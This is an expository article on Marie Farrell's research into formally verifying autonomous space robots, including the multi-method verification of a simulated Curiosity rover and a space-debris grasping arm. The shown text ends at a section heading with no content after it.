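# Marie Farrell's work on verifying autonomous space robots, including the Curiosity rover study

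## Why autonomous space robots are hard to verify, and the methods available

Marie Farrell is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who works on verifying autonomous robots, especially space robots. She looks for ways to show, by mathematical proof where possible, that a robot's software behaves as it should. Her 2017 doctorate at Maynooth University in Ireland concerned Event-B, a language for specifying software precisely. It used the theory of institutions, a mathematical framework for relating different logics, so that engineers could combine Event-B specifications with specifications in other languages. According to her website, Farrell then worked on FAIR-SPACE, a publicly funded British research hub for space robotics, and later on requirements for an aircraft engine controller. In 2022 she began a five-year Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship entitled "Strong Software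 Reliability for Autonomous Space Robotics". The academy's *Research Fellowships 2022* explains that without "a fundamental change" in how such systems are verified, engineers, governments and companies will have little confidence in them. In her lecture slides, *Strong Software Reliability for Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell (2023) favours heterogeneous verification, which uses different methods, formal and non-formal, for different parts of one system.

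Autonomous space robots are hard to verify partly because of distance. A radio command takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock as it drives, and the rover must navigate by itself. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, point out that a software failure in space often means the loss of the mission and can endanger astronauts nearby. Repair is rarely an option, even close to Earth. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, worked on a robot aboard the International Space Station, and they could neither bring it back to Earth nor ask for astronaut time to update their software.

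The other difficulty is the autonomy itself. When a robot follows a fixed sequence of commands, engineers can write down the right behaviour in advance and check the robot against it. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Farrell co-wrote, argues that nobody can list every possible decision and its correct answer unless the environment is especially simple. An autonomous system in space will therefore make decisions that its designers never scripted, so they must verify how it decides.

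### Programs, requirements and time

Verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means establishing that it does what its users need. A robot can meet every stated requirement and still fail validation. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to check that a program, or a model of the program, has a stated property.

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. On a rover, one node might drive the wheels while another processes camera images. In much of Farrell's work, an agent makes the rover's high-level decisions. An agent here is a program that chooses what to do using explicit beliefs ("the battery is at 30 per cent"), goals ("photograph the rock at B") and intentions ("drive to B by the northern route"). Because the beliefs and goals are represented as symbols,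 a person or a tool can trace why the agent made a decision, which is much harder with a neural network. In a position piece on formal methods, Luckcuck and Farrell argue that the chance to verify a system's decisions "should not be squandered", and they urge designers to consider this difference when choosing how to build the autonomy.

Requirements on behaviour over time need temporal logic, whose main operators are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Farrell's slides give three requirements for a rover: it shall not run out of battery, it shall not collide with an obstacle, and it shall visit all reachable points of interest. The first two become □¬flat and □¬collision, and the third becomes ◇visited(p) for every reachable point p. The operators can be combined, so □(low → ◇charging) means that whenever the battery is low, the rover charges at that moment or later. Because ◇ sets no deadline,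 a rover that recharges a year later still satisfies this formula. Where time matters, engineers add bounds. For example, ◇[0,60] charging means that the rover charges within sixty time steps, and □[0,3] p means that p holds now and for the next three steps.

### Model checking

A model checker takes a model of the system and a property, usually written in temporal logic, and searches every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property.

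A rover model might have five sites to visit and eleven battery levels, from 0 to 10. Each state records the rover's position, its charge and the sites it has visited, so there are at most 5 × 11 × 2⁵ = 1,760 states, and a computer can easily search them all. If the planner can send the rover from site 4 to site 5 on its last unit of charge, the search finds the route that ends with a flat battery, and an engineer can replay it step by step.

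With twenty sites, the same calculation gives about 231 million states. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and they simplify their models to limit it. The result then holds only for the simplified model. If soft sand makes the real drive use two units of charge where the model has one, the real rover might not get back even if the model passes the check. Some tools, called program model checkers, narrow this gap by searching the actual code, and researchers have used one on agents that control simulated satellites. Other tools attach probabilities to the steps and calculate how likely a property is to hold.

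### Theorem proving

Theorem proving replaces the search with deduction, so it can cover infinitely many cases at once. The prover takes a program or model together with statements about it, such as pre-conditions, which must hold when a piece of code starts, and post-conditions, which must hold when it finishes. To verify a loop, the prover usually also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after each pass.

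Suppose a rover's obstacle sensor delivers n distance readings, d[0] to d[n−1], and a loop finds the smallest of them, m. The pre-condition is n > 0, since an empty list has no smallest reading. The post-condition is that m ≤ d[k] for every k from 0 to n−1. A suitable invariant is that, once the loop has dealt with the first i readings, m ≤ d[k] for every k < i. The proof then goes as follows:

- Before the loop starts, m = d[0] and i = 1, so the invariant holds.
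- Each pass replaces m by the smaller of m and d[i], then adds one to i. If the invariant held before the pass, it holds after it.
- The loop stops when i = n, and at that point the invariant is the post-condition.

The argument works for any number of readings and any values. The tool produces either a proof or a step it could not prove. An unproved step does not mean that the code is wrong, because the invariant may be too weak, or the logic may be one in which no procedure can settle every statement. People do much of the proving by hand in proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Coq, while Dafny, the language and verifier that Farrell uses in several studies, automates most of it.

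A proof also covers only what its specification states. The post-condition above is too weak, because code that always returned zero would satisfy it, since no distance is less than zero. Requiring m to be one of the readings fixes this. The proof also doesn't show that the readings are accurate. Dust on the sensor could distort them and endanger the rover, even though the theorem would still be true.

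### Runtime verification

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A program called a monitor receives events from the system and reports whether the events so far are consistent with a formal property. A violation can trigger a recovery procedure. Cardoso and colleagues describe an example that drew on realistic log files from the Curiosity rover. The property was that the system does not dispatch a command again until that command is complete. A monitor for this only has to keep a list of unfinished commands and report a violation when one of them is dispatched again.

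Monitors cope well with large systems and changing surroundings because they need no model of either. Their drawback is "limited execution coverage" (*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, 2024), since a monitor checks only the run it observes. A finite run can refute a □ property but can never confirm it for all time. It can confirm a ◇ property but cannot refute one that has no deadline, which is one reason monitoring tools often use time bounds. Someone also has to write the property correctly, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls the biggest bottleneck to using runtime verification successfully.

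### Testing

A test runs a system in a chosen scenario and compares the result with the expected one. Engineers might drive a rover towards a rock at twenty different speeds and see whether it stops each time. Twenty passes are good evidence, but they don't prove that the rover will stop at any other speed. However, engineers can test the finished rover itself, so the results don't have to depend on a model that might be wrong.

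The real Curiosity went through a long programme of this kind. Its engineers began with single functions and worked up to rehearsals of mission phases, such as the rover's first day on Mars. Because time was limited, those rehearsals covered only high- and medium-priority objectives.

### What the 2021 review counted

Cardoso and colleagues found most of the papers they reviewed by going through recent conferences and workshops, including the NASA Formal Methods Symposium and the workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems, which Luckcuck and Farrell founded in 2019. They added papers they knew through FAIR-SPACE and their contacts among space researchers, and searched sites such as Google Scholar for others from the previous five years. They included some work on aircraft because NASA does a lot of research in that area and many of the methods could also apply to space.

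Cardoso and colleagues' closing table sorts the research by method. It lists 13 works under model checking, 7 under runtime verification, 6 under theorem proving, 4 under software testing and 3 under "other". The 33 entries cover 29 different works because some appear more than once. The study of a simulated Curiosity that Farrell co-wrote, for example, is in three rows. Model checking is the largest group, at a little under half of the works, although Cardoso and colleagues say it makes up the majority of the research.

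They also warn against reading too much into the low figure for testing. The table covers only peer-reviewed research, so it does not show how much testing space engineers do. The choice of venues must also have lowered the figure, since a symposium on formal methods is an unlikely place to publish a test campaign.

### Robonaut2

One of the runtime verification entries concerns a robot that went wrong in orbit. Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that runs ROS and was built to help astronauts on the space station. Cardoso and colleagues report that it had been through formal verification and still developed a fault once it was there. (Kempa and colleagues, whose account is first-hand, make the point only about formally verified systems in general.)

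To stay safe around people, the robot limits the force in its leg joints by measuring how far a spring in each joint has twisted. Occasionally, a position sensor in a knee started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control software could not distinguish this error from a very high torque, so the robot froze in a confined space, sometimes in the middle of a task, until ground control in Houston had worked out the cause.

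Kempa and colleagues wanted to add a monitor that could tell a faulty sensor from a real overload. It had to fit into the unused part of a chip beside the knee. The existing tool was too big, so they redesigned its algorithms and proved the new ones correct. Their first property used a vote among three estimates of each joint's position, two from position sensors and one from the motor's encoder. If the two sensors differed by more than one radian, the property identified the one that disagreed with the encoder as faulty.

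Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the same fault, and the team could run the monitor on recorded data. During the fault, the encoder reading jumped to an impossible 998 radians, so it couldn't be used to determine which sensor was wrong. The revised property treats that jump as the sign of a fault and identifies the faulty sensor as the one whose reading moved at the same moment. On hardware borrowed from NASA, the monitor caught the recorded faults and gave no false alarms in normal operation. This is a good result, but it comes from ground tests and not yet from a trial on the station. It also supports the remark about bottlenecks, because the first monitor could have evaluated its formula perfectly and still identified the wrong sensor if the formula rested on a false assumption about the robot, as it did.

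### Neural networks in spacecraft

In 2021 Cardoso and colleagues wrote that the formal methods then available for machine learning worked only on small systems or gave approximate answers. For deep neural networks, such as those in a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, tools could verify simple properties about how inputs relate to outputs, "but not about how the network actually works". Symbolic systems such as agents had been successfully verified more often.

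Since then researchers have proved properties of a network and a spacecraft moving together, which is harder than checking the network alone because each command changes the state that determines the next one. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe such a proof for a network that steers one simulated spacecraft to dock with another in two dimensions. From any starting point in a bounded region, the craft eventually docks, and never above a safe speed. They call the result state of the art but say it also shows the limits of current methods, which need few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics. For anything larger, the programme relied on run time assurance, a filter between the network and the thrusters that passes safe commands and alters unsafe ones. The safety argument then depends on the filter and requires no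 proof about the network.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) compares six verification tools on twelve standard problems. For each time step, these tools calculate a region guaranteed to contain every state the vehicle could be in, then check that the regions avoid danger and that the vehicle reaches its goal. Three of the tools certified a neural network that controls a spacecraft's attitude (the direction it points in), taking 2.4, 3.5 and 20 seconds. None could certify docking in two dimensions, though that problem has fewer state variables. This inconclusive result does not mean that the controller is unsafe, nor does it contradict the earlier docking proof, which used a different method and set-up. It does suggest that success on one network is weak evidence of success on another. Akinwande and colleagues write that existing solvers cannot yet handle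 the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomy applications.

A neural network has flown without such a proof. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, regard formal verification as impractical for complex spacecraft control and rely on staged testing instead. Their network sets where a small satellite points, to keep a sensor on target and away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware connected. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands. In orbit, the network kept the sensor out of the 45-degree zone around the Sun, even when that meant losing the target, and simulations that started from the actual flight conditions closely matched what the satellite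 did. A separate statistical program, which they call a watchdog, predicted the loss of the target several minutes in advance.

The 2021 judgement therefore needs some revision, but less than one might expect after five years. Proofs can now cover the behaviour of small controllers in motion, while larger ones are flown on the basis of tests and monitors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, still lists scale and the narrow range of expressible properties among the open challenges for neural networks.

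### The missing combination

The main finding of the 2021 review by Cardoso and colleagues was that too few approaches combined different forms of verification into a guarantee for the whole system. Some research on this existed by then, but they called it "an open and complex problem". They judged that the individual methods had made good progress and had worked well on systems that engineers can treat as a single block. Space robots are seldom like that, because they consist of many components, which engineers specify at different levels of detail and which suit different methods. For example, engineers may have proved that an agent never chooses to enter a crater, and the node that drives the wheels may have passed its tests, but neither result establishes that the rover will stay out of the crater.

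## Four kinds of check on a simulated Curiosity rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues applied four verification methods to different parts of a simulated Curiosity, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 2012. They added a decision-making agent that the real rover does not have. They did not verify NASA's flight software, which does not use ROS. The simulation came from The Construct, a website that teaches ROS. Its developers built the simulation from 3D models of the rover and the Martian terrain that NASA had published, and they called it "a first basic version" in their announcement, *The NASA Curiosity Rover ROSject is now open source*.

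### The real rover

NASA's engineers relied on testing for the real Curiosity. In the rehearsal of its first day on Mars, the rover took pictures, checked that its instruments responded, made radio contact, shut down and restarted, as Cardoso and colleagues report in their 2021 review. Such rehearsals went on for a year before launch, according to *Verification for space robotics*, a book chapter by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues about a closely related version of the simulation.

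Curiosity carries one program that makes scientific choices by itself. AEGIS selects rocks as targets for a laser on the rover's mast, which turns a little of the rock into plasma for analysis. Engineers installed it in October 2015, three years after the landing. Because a badly aimed laser could damage the rover, they tested AEGIS thoroughly in simulation and then on Mars before they let the science team use it. Cardoso and colleagues note in the chapter that nobody has published a formal verification of AEGIS.

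Mars rovers have gained some independence since then. JPL, which runs the rovers for NASA, reported in *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025) that engineers have given Curiosity more autonomy and let it do several things at once, such as sending data to an orbiter while it drives or takes pictures. In December 2025 a newer rover, Perseverance, drove two routes planned by generative AI, the first such drives on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL engineers used its model Claude to plot the route on Earth and then sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance decided only how to get from one waypoint to the next.

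The agent in the 2020 study goes further by deciding on board which waypoint to visit. It does not have to wait for a message from Earth, which takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive.

### The mission and the parts

The simulated rover starts at point o and sets up its wheels, arm and mast. Then it patrols waypoints A, B and C in a repeating loop. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the rover should skip it until the level falls. To collect data it needs its arm and mast open, but opening them is unsafe in strong wind. The agent has the map coordinates of every waypoint from the start. Cardoso and colleagues did not model the battery and assumed that it always holds enough charge, so the study does not address the first requirement in Farrell's slides, that a rover shall not run out of battery.

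They wrote the agent in GWENDOLEN, a programming language for agents with beliefs, goals and intentions. A GWENDOLEN program consists largely of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. One plan in the book chapter's version starts when the agent comes to believe that a movement is complete. Its guard requires the agent to believe that it is patrolling A and that it is time to turn towards the next waypoint. If the agent holds both beliefs, it carries out the body, which includes closing the mast.

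The agent has four actions: drive in a given direction, move to a waypoint, open or close the arm, and open or close the mast. Because GWENDOLEN runs in Java and ROS nodes use C++ or Python, a library called rosbridge carries messages between them. In ROS, the wheels, arm and mast each have a client node, which passes the agent's instructions on as goals, and a server node, which operates the hardware and returns results. The original simulation used a simpler request-and-reply scheme for a human operator. Cardoso and colleagues replaced it so that the agent could follow a task's progress and cancel the task.

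To compare the four checks, suppose the rover is at A and the readings for B are wind 3 and radiation 6. The study treats readings below 5 as safe (it gives no units), so the rover should skip B and drive to C.

### The agent's code

Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, is a program model checker for agents, so it works on the GWENDOLEN program itself. One of the properties that Cardoso and colleagues verified was:

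`□(A_rover move_to_waypoint(B) → ◇ B_rover at(B))`

Here `A_rover` marks an action by the agent, `B_rover` marks a belief, and the B in brackets is the waypoint. The formula means that whenever the agent takes the action of moving to B, it will believe at that moment or later that it is at B. They verified separate versions of the formula for A and C because AJPF properties cannot contain a variable that stands for any waypoint.

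This property concerns the agent's belief about the rover's location, which could be wrong. If the wheels slipped and the rover stopped ten metres short, but the wheels server still reported success, the agent could believe that it had arrived and the formula would be true. AJPF cannot check the rover's actual location, because its properties can refer only to an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. Checking beliefs is still useful because nobody can model the Martian surface exactly. A model checker can establish that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs, and engineers can then examine separately whether those beliefs are accurate.

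The formula is little help when the radiation at B is 6. If the agent skips B, it never takes the action `move_to_waypoint(B)`, so the formula is automatically true for that trip. The formula would also be true if the agent drove straight into the radiation and then believed it was at B. Ruling out the second case requires a different property, for example that the agent never moves to B while it believes the radiation there is high. Cardoso and colleagues print only some of the properties they verified, so they may have checked one like this.

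### The response to sensor readings

For the connection between the agent and its surroundings they used Dafny. They wrote a simplified model of how the agent responds to its input, together with the conditions it had to meet. Dafny translates such a model into logical statements, and an automatic prover called Z3 tries to prove them. One condition is that the agent selects no actions until the wheels, arm and mast are all ready. Another belongs to a method called `getEnvironment()`, which turns the wind and radiation readings for a waypoint into a status, `e`:

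`ensures windspeed < 5 && radiation < 5 ==> e == Fine`

The post-condition requires the status to be "Fine" if both readings are below 5. With wind 3 and radiation 6, the part before the arrow is false, so the post-condition allows any status, including "Fine". A method that ignored its readings and always returned "Fine" would therefore satisfy it.

The model also has a loop invariant that seems to deal with this case:

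`invariant !(current == B && env == Radiation)`

The invariant means that the rover is never at B while the status is "Radiation". This protects the rover only if a reading of 6 produces that status. If `getEnvironment()` returned "Fine" for a reading of 6, the rover could drive to B without breaking the invariant. Dafny could still prove the invariant, because the loop only has to keep the rover away from B when the status is "Radiation".

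A second post-condition, such as `radiation >= 5 ==> e == Radiation`, would close the gap. It would have to be stated even if the code inside `getEnvironment()` already behaved that way, because Dafny uses a method's post-conditions and ignores its body when verifying code that calls it. The paper's excerpts from the Dafny model do not include this condition, but the complete model in the study's online repository may. The excerpts alone do not establish that the rover avoids B when the radiation is 6.

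The model's `getRad()` method describes only how the radiation at B decays over time. This suits a rover waiting for a waypoint to become safe, but it does not cover a rover already parked at B when the radiation rises.

Even a complete Dafny proof would apply only to the model, not to the GWENDOLEN program that controls the simulated rover. AJPF checked that program, but the published properties do not cover radiation. Concluding that the agent avoids radiation would require showing that the program makes the same choices as the Dafny model, which Cardoso and colleagues did not prove.

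### Messages between the nodes

Once the agent has decided to drive to C, its instruction must pass through client and server nodes to reach the wheels. AJPF cannot check these nodes because they are not agent programs. Cardoso and colleagues instead modelled them in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a language that describes a system as processes that perform events in sequence. Working from the ROS code, they wrote one CSP file for each pair of nodes and another for the behaviour that all the servers share. The model checker FDR4 then compared the sequences of events that the model allows with the required ones.

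They checked three properties:

- When a client sends a goal, the correct server begins to execute it.
- When a client sends a goal, it eventually receives a result.
- When the agent instructs a client to act, the server informs the agent that it is ready, and the agent eventually receives a result.

As an example of the second property, they give this specification for the arm:

`send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP`

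The arm client sends a goal with any content, the arm's goal is executed, and the process ends. The line has no separate event for receiving a result, so unless `executeGoal` includes returning the result, the line looks closer to the first property than to the second.

In the example, these checks support the claim that a goal to drive to C reaches the wheels server, not the arm or the mast, and that a result comes back. A goal to drive to B would also pass, because none of the three properties depends on radiation. A result doesn't necessarily mean success, because a ROS server can also return one after abandoning a task. The checks cover a model of the nodes, so they would not reveal a programming error that the model leaves out.

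### Monitors during the run

The remaining check runs alongside the simulation. It uses ROSMonitoring, a tool that Ferrando, Cardoso and four others built. ROS nodes usually communicate through named channels called topics: one node publishes messages on a topic, and any node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *ROSMonitoring*, explain how the tool gets between the two with an example in which a "talker" node publishes on a topic called `chatter` and a "listener" node subscribes to it:

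1. The tool changes the talker's settings so that it publishes on a new topic, `chatter_mon`. The listener now receives nothing.
2. A monitor, which the tool generates automatically, subscribes to `chatter_mon` and receives each message.
3. The monitor sends the message to a separate program called an oracle, which checks it against a formal property and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, the monitor publishes the message on `chatter` and the listener receives it as usual. If not, the monitor can block the message.

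A monitor can also record messages without intercepting them. Because the oracle is separate, engineers can change the logic they use to write properties without changing the monitor.

Ferrando and colleagues tried the blocking version on the Curiosity simulation. Their property limited the speed in a wheel command to 10 for a turn and 15 for driving forwards or backwards, and the monitor blocked commands that were too fast. They chose these limits after tests, to keep the rover from rolling over. The limit may be weaker for driving backwards, because the property accepts any backward speed of at most 15, and the agent in the book chapter's version of the simulation gives backward speeds as negative numbers. If the wheel messages keep the minus sign, a command to reverse at −40 would pass.

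In the study of the whole rover, the monitors had another purpose, to test during a run whether the Dafny model's assumptions were true. Part of the property, `wind_speed(_) >> wind_speed_at_least(0)*`, requires every wind reading to be at least zero, and a matching line covers radiation. The rest repeats the Dafny condition that low readings imply "Fine", but changes "below 5" to "up to 4". The two agree for whole numbers, but a reading of 4.5 would apparently meet the Dafny condition but not the monitor's.

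Readings of 3 and 6 satisfy this property because both are at least zero and the radiation is too high for the rule about "Fine" to apply. The monitor has the same gap as the Dafny post-condition it came from, so it would not report a violation even if the status were "Fine". A reading of −6 would violate the property, and engineers would learn that a sensor had failed in a way the Dafny model did not allow for.

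A more dangerous fault would be a radiation sensor stuck at 2 while the true level is 6. Both readings are below 5, so the status is "Fine", as the Dafny condition requires. The agent drives to B and believes it has arrived, the messages reach the right servers, and a reading of 2 doesn't trigger the monitor. Every property quoted here holds even though the rover is in unsafe radiation. Catching this fault would take a second sensor or other independent evidence about the radiation.

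### What the monitors cost

A monitor that intercepts messages also delays them. Ferrando and colleagues measured this delay with ten nodes and ten topics on an ordinary four-core computer. At 1,000 messages per second in total, the delay was negligible, at less than a millisecond. At 5,000, a single monitor added an overhead of about 270 per cent, but ten monitors, one for each topic, reduced it to about 9 per cent. At 10,000, even ten monitors could not keep up. The bottleneck was the oracle, which has to receive messages one at a time to preserve their order. Checking the property in these tests also took very little computation, so a more complicated property could add more delay.

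The 2021 review by Cardoso and colleagues overstates these results when it reports minimal or no overhead up to 5,000 messages per second. At that rate, this is roughly true only when several monitors share the work. The overhead may not matter much for a slow-moving rover. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) describes a simulated inspection rover on which monitors added almost no overhead, even as the number of waypoints grew, though those monitors only observed the system and blocked nothing.

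The original tool could monitor only topics. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) extended it to services, the request-and-reply messages that the Curiosity simulation initially used.

### Limits of the study, and the case for accepting them

The Dafny and CSP models were written by hand, and no proof connects either model to the running code. Cardoso and colleagues do not report how long the proofs took or how many states the model checkers explored, so the study offers little evidence about whether the methods would work on a larger rover. They also do not report any errors that the checks found. They count simulation as evidence but give no test results for the rover as a whole.

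The largest gap is in how the four results are connected. The monitors connect the Dafny model to the simulation run by testing the model's assumptions on real messages, but the other connections are informal. No theorem combines the results about the agent, its input and its messages to prove that the rover stays out of dangerous radiation.

Cardoso and colleagues used several methods because a tool for agent programs would generally not work on message passing, and they considered it infeasible at the time to verify the C++ and Python code of the ROS nodes directly. They chose a suitable method for each part and used monitors where they could not prove properties of the code. They accept that other tools might have suited some parts equally well. In the book chapter, Cardoso and colleagues also argue more generally that they have more confidence in a part that has been through several kinds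 of check, because proofs and tests have different weaknesses.

This argument supports using several methods on the same part, so that one can find errors that another misses. The Curiosity study mostly used a different method for each part, which makes the links between parts more important. Cardoso and colleagues left those links to future work. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) built on the study to supply some of them.

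## Verifying a robot arm that grasps space debris

The Curiosity study was done entirely in simulation, with an agent written for the study. Farrell's work on space debris started from a program that two robotics engineers had almost finished, and it included tests on real robot arms. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of this work.

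The task is to capture a spent rocket motor so that a spacecraft can remove it from orbit. Launch products such as spent rocket stages make up about 18 per cent of catalogued debris. The spacecraft's arm grips the motor by its nozzle, a strong, distinctively curved part found on most spacecraft and rocket bodies. The motor has no software and plays no active part in the capture.

### How the algorithm chooses a grasp

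Nikos Mavrakis and Yang Gao published the grasping algorithm in 2019. It works in six steps:

1. A depth sensor produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions on the surfaces in view. The algorithm removes every point beyond a set depth. This should leave only the nozzle, which sticks out from the body behind it.
2. To save time, it thins the cloud to roughly one point per small cube of space. It then drops isolated points, which are probably noise.
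3. For each remaining point, it calculates the average position of the neighbours within a set radius and the distance from the point to that average. The distance is close to zero in the middle of a flat area and larger at an edge, so it measures how smooth the surface is.
4. It combines each point's three coordinates with its smoothness and groups similar points into patches. The points in a patch are close together and about equally smooth.
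5. It finds the main directions in which each patch extends, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. These directions give a position and orientation for the gripper, which is a candidate grasp.
6. It chooses the best candidate according to criteria for what the gripper can reach.

In a 2020 conference paper, Farrell, Mavrakis, Clare Dixon and Gao modelled this algorithm in Dafny and proved that it met three requirements on the choice of grasp. The 2022 journal paper extended the work from the algorithm to the whole system. It added a model of the system's architecture, a full set of requirements, runtime monitors and experiments, and revised the Dafny model. According to the journal paper's author statement, Farrell and Mavrakis developed the requirements and built the Dafny model together, and Farrell wrote the requirements in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation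 Tool. Angelo Ferrando developed the monitors, and Mavrakis built the simulation and ran the experiments.

### Writing the requirements in FRET

The architecture model shows the parts of the system and the data passed between them. The spacecraft has a camera, an arm and a gripper. One software component processes the image, a second finds the best grasp and a third controls the arm and gripper. The original Python program combined the first two jobs in a single piece of code. Farrell and colleagues split that code so that they could write requirements for each job and monitor the data passed between them.

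Farrell and her colleagues began with two requirements for the whole system. R1 requires the spacecraft to grasp the target at the best grasp pose and draw it closer, and R2 requires it not to collide with the target. They then derived eighteen detailed requirements from these two.

FRET accepts requirements in a restricted form of English with six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The tool translates each sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of its meaning, so an engineer who doesn't read logic can check the requirement. In the examples below, BGP is the best grasp pose, TGT the target, SVA the arm and SVG the gripper.

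| | Requirement in English | Formal response in FRET | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1.2 | The target is motionless before contact | `if !contact(SVA, TGT) then motionless(TGT)` | Set up that way in the experiments |
| R1.3.2 | The point cloud is not empty | `length(p) > 0` | Monitor; assumed in Dafny |
| R1.5.2 | The software generates several candidate grasps | `length(grasps) ≥ 0` | Dafny |
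| R1.8 | The arm captures the target at the best grasp pose | `captured(TGT) ⇒ contactpoint(SVA, TGT) = BGP` | Monitor |
| R2.3 | The gripper applies 180 newtons after contact | `captured(TGT) ⇒ force = 180` | Monitor |

The formal version of R1.5.2 is always true, because no list has a negative length. A program that never found a grasp would satisfy it, even though "several" means at least two. In English, R1.5.1 requires the grasp to be at least 1 cm from the edge of the nozzle, but the FRET version requires the distance to equal 1, so a grasp 2 cm from the edge would violate it. Both formal versions are valid in FRET, which makes engineers write precise requirements but does not check that they match what the engineers intended.

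FRET can also export code for other verification tools, but those tools work with Simulink, a modelling environment, while the grasping system was a ROS program in Python. Farrell and colleagues therefore used the FRET sentences as a guide when writing the Dafny conditions.

### What the Dafny proofs establish

They modelled the image-processing and grasp-selection components in Dafny, partly because it resembles Python. For image processing, the pre-condition is that the camera's point cloud contains at least one point. The post-conditions are that the filtered cloud is not empty and is no larger than the original. The model also requires the cubes used for thinning to have a positive size, which was not among the twenty requirements but is necessary for the proof. Once the annotations were in place, Dafny proved every condition automatically.

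The 2022 model guarantees that the filtered cloud is never empty, but the cloud may contain only points that the filter was supposed to remove. If the camera is too far away, every point may lie beyond the depth limit, and an ordinary filter would return nothing. Farrell and colleagues added an `if` statement that returns a copy of the unfiltered cloud in this case. The next component would then look for a grasp among those points, perhaps on the body behind the nozzle. Farrell and colleagues present the `if` statement as a change to the model and do not say whether the Python program does the same.

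The depth filter's post-conditions would not expose the problem. They require the output to be non-empty, no larger than the input, equal to the input if the sizes match, and stored in new memory. A method that copied its input without filtering it would satisfy all four. The loop invariants describe the filtering in more detail, but proofs about the calling code can rely only on the post-conditions, as in the Curiosity model.

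For grasp selection, Dafny proved that the chosen grasp is one of the candidates, that the selection method picks the one with the smallest angle score, and that the model raises a flag if there are no candidates. If there are candidates but none meets the criteria, the model returns the first in the list without raising the flag, and the controller would treat it as the best grasp. A poor grasp might be better than none on some missions but not on others, since a failed attempt could push the target away. Either way, this grasp is not optimal in the sense of R1.5.1, and R1.6 requires an error message when no best grasp exists.

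The Dafny model simplifies the Python program in two ways. The program calls library functions that Dafny does not have, so Farrell and colleagues wrote simple versions of them, and the proofs cover only those versions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, while Python rounds. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so the program could reject a point exactly on a threshold when the model would keep it. Losing one point from a large cloud would rarely matter, but the proofs do not rule out a case where it does.

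Farrell and colleagues remark that loop invariants can be difficult to write and often need an experienced Dafny user. By October 2026, AI could do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had historically taken experts years. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specification and modelling. The weak points of the debris study are also in its specification and modelling, in conditions such as `length(grasps) ≥ 0`.

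### A monitor and its verdicts

Ferrando used ROSMonitoring, the tool that checked messages in the Curiosity simulation, to build monitors for eight requirements. Most of these requirements depend on what the arm physically does, such as how hard it grips and how far it pulls, so they would be hard to prove in Dafny.

Each monitor gives one of four verdicts. The final verdicts are ⊤ (satisfied) and ⊥ (violated), and no later event can change them. The provisional verdicts are ?⊤, when the run satisfies the property so far, and ?⊥, when it does not but still could. For R1.8 the property is `■(grasp → near)`, where ■ means "always up to now" and `near` means that the gripper is near the chosen point. The monitor is a small state machine:

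| State | Event | Next state | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | No grasp | Waiting | ?⊤ |
| Waiting | Grasp | Checking | ?⊥ |
| Waiting | End of run | Satisfied | ⊤ |
| Checking | Gripper near the point | Waiting | ?⊤ |
| Checking | Gripper not near the point | Violated | ⊥ |
| Checking | End of run | Violated | ⊥ |
| Violated | Any event | Violated | ⊥ |

If the log of a run contains "no grasp", "grasp", "near" and "end", the verdicts are ?⊤, ?⊥, ?⊤ and ⊤. If the log stopped right after "grasp", the final verdict would be ⊥, because the log would contain no evidence that the gripper was in the right place. The monitor can give a final ⊤ here only because the run is over.

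In these experiments the monitors read log files after each run. Farrell and colleagues point out that a monitor evaluates a log and a live stream in the same way, and they call the step to live monitoring "simple and straightforward". This is a fair description of the logic, but a live monitor is useful only if the arm can react to a violation in time, and they left handling failures to future work.

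### Simulation, testbed and an injected fault

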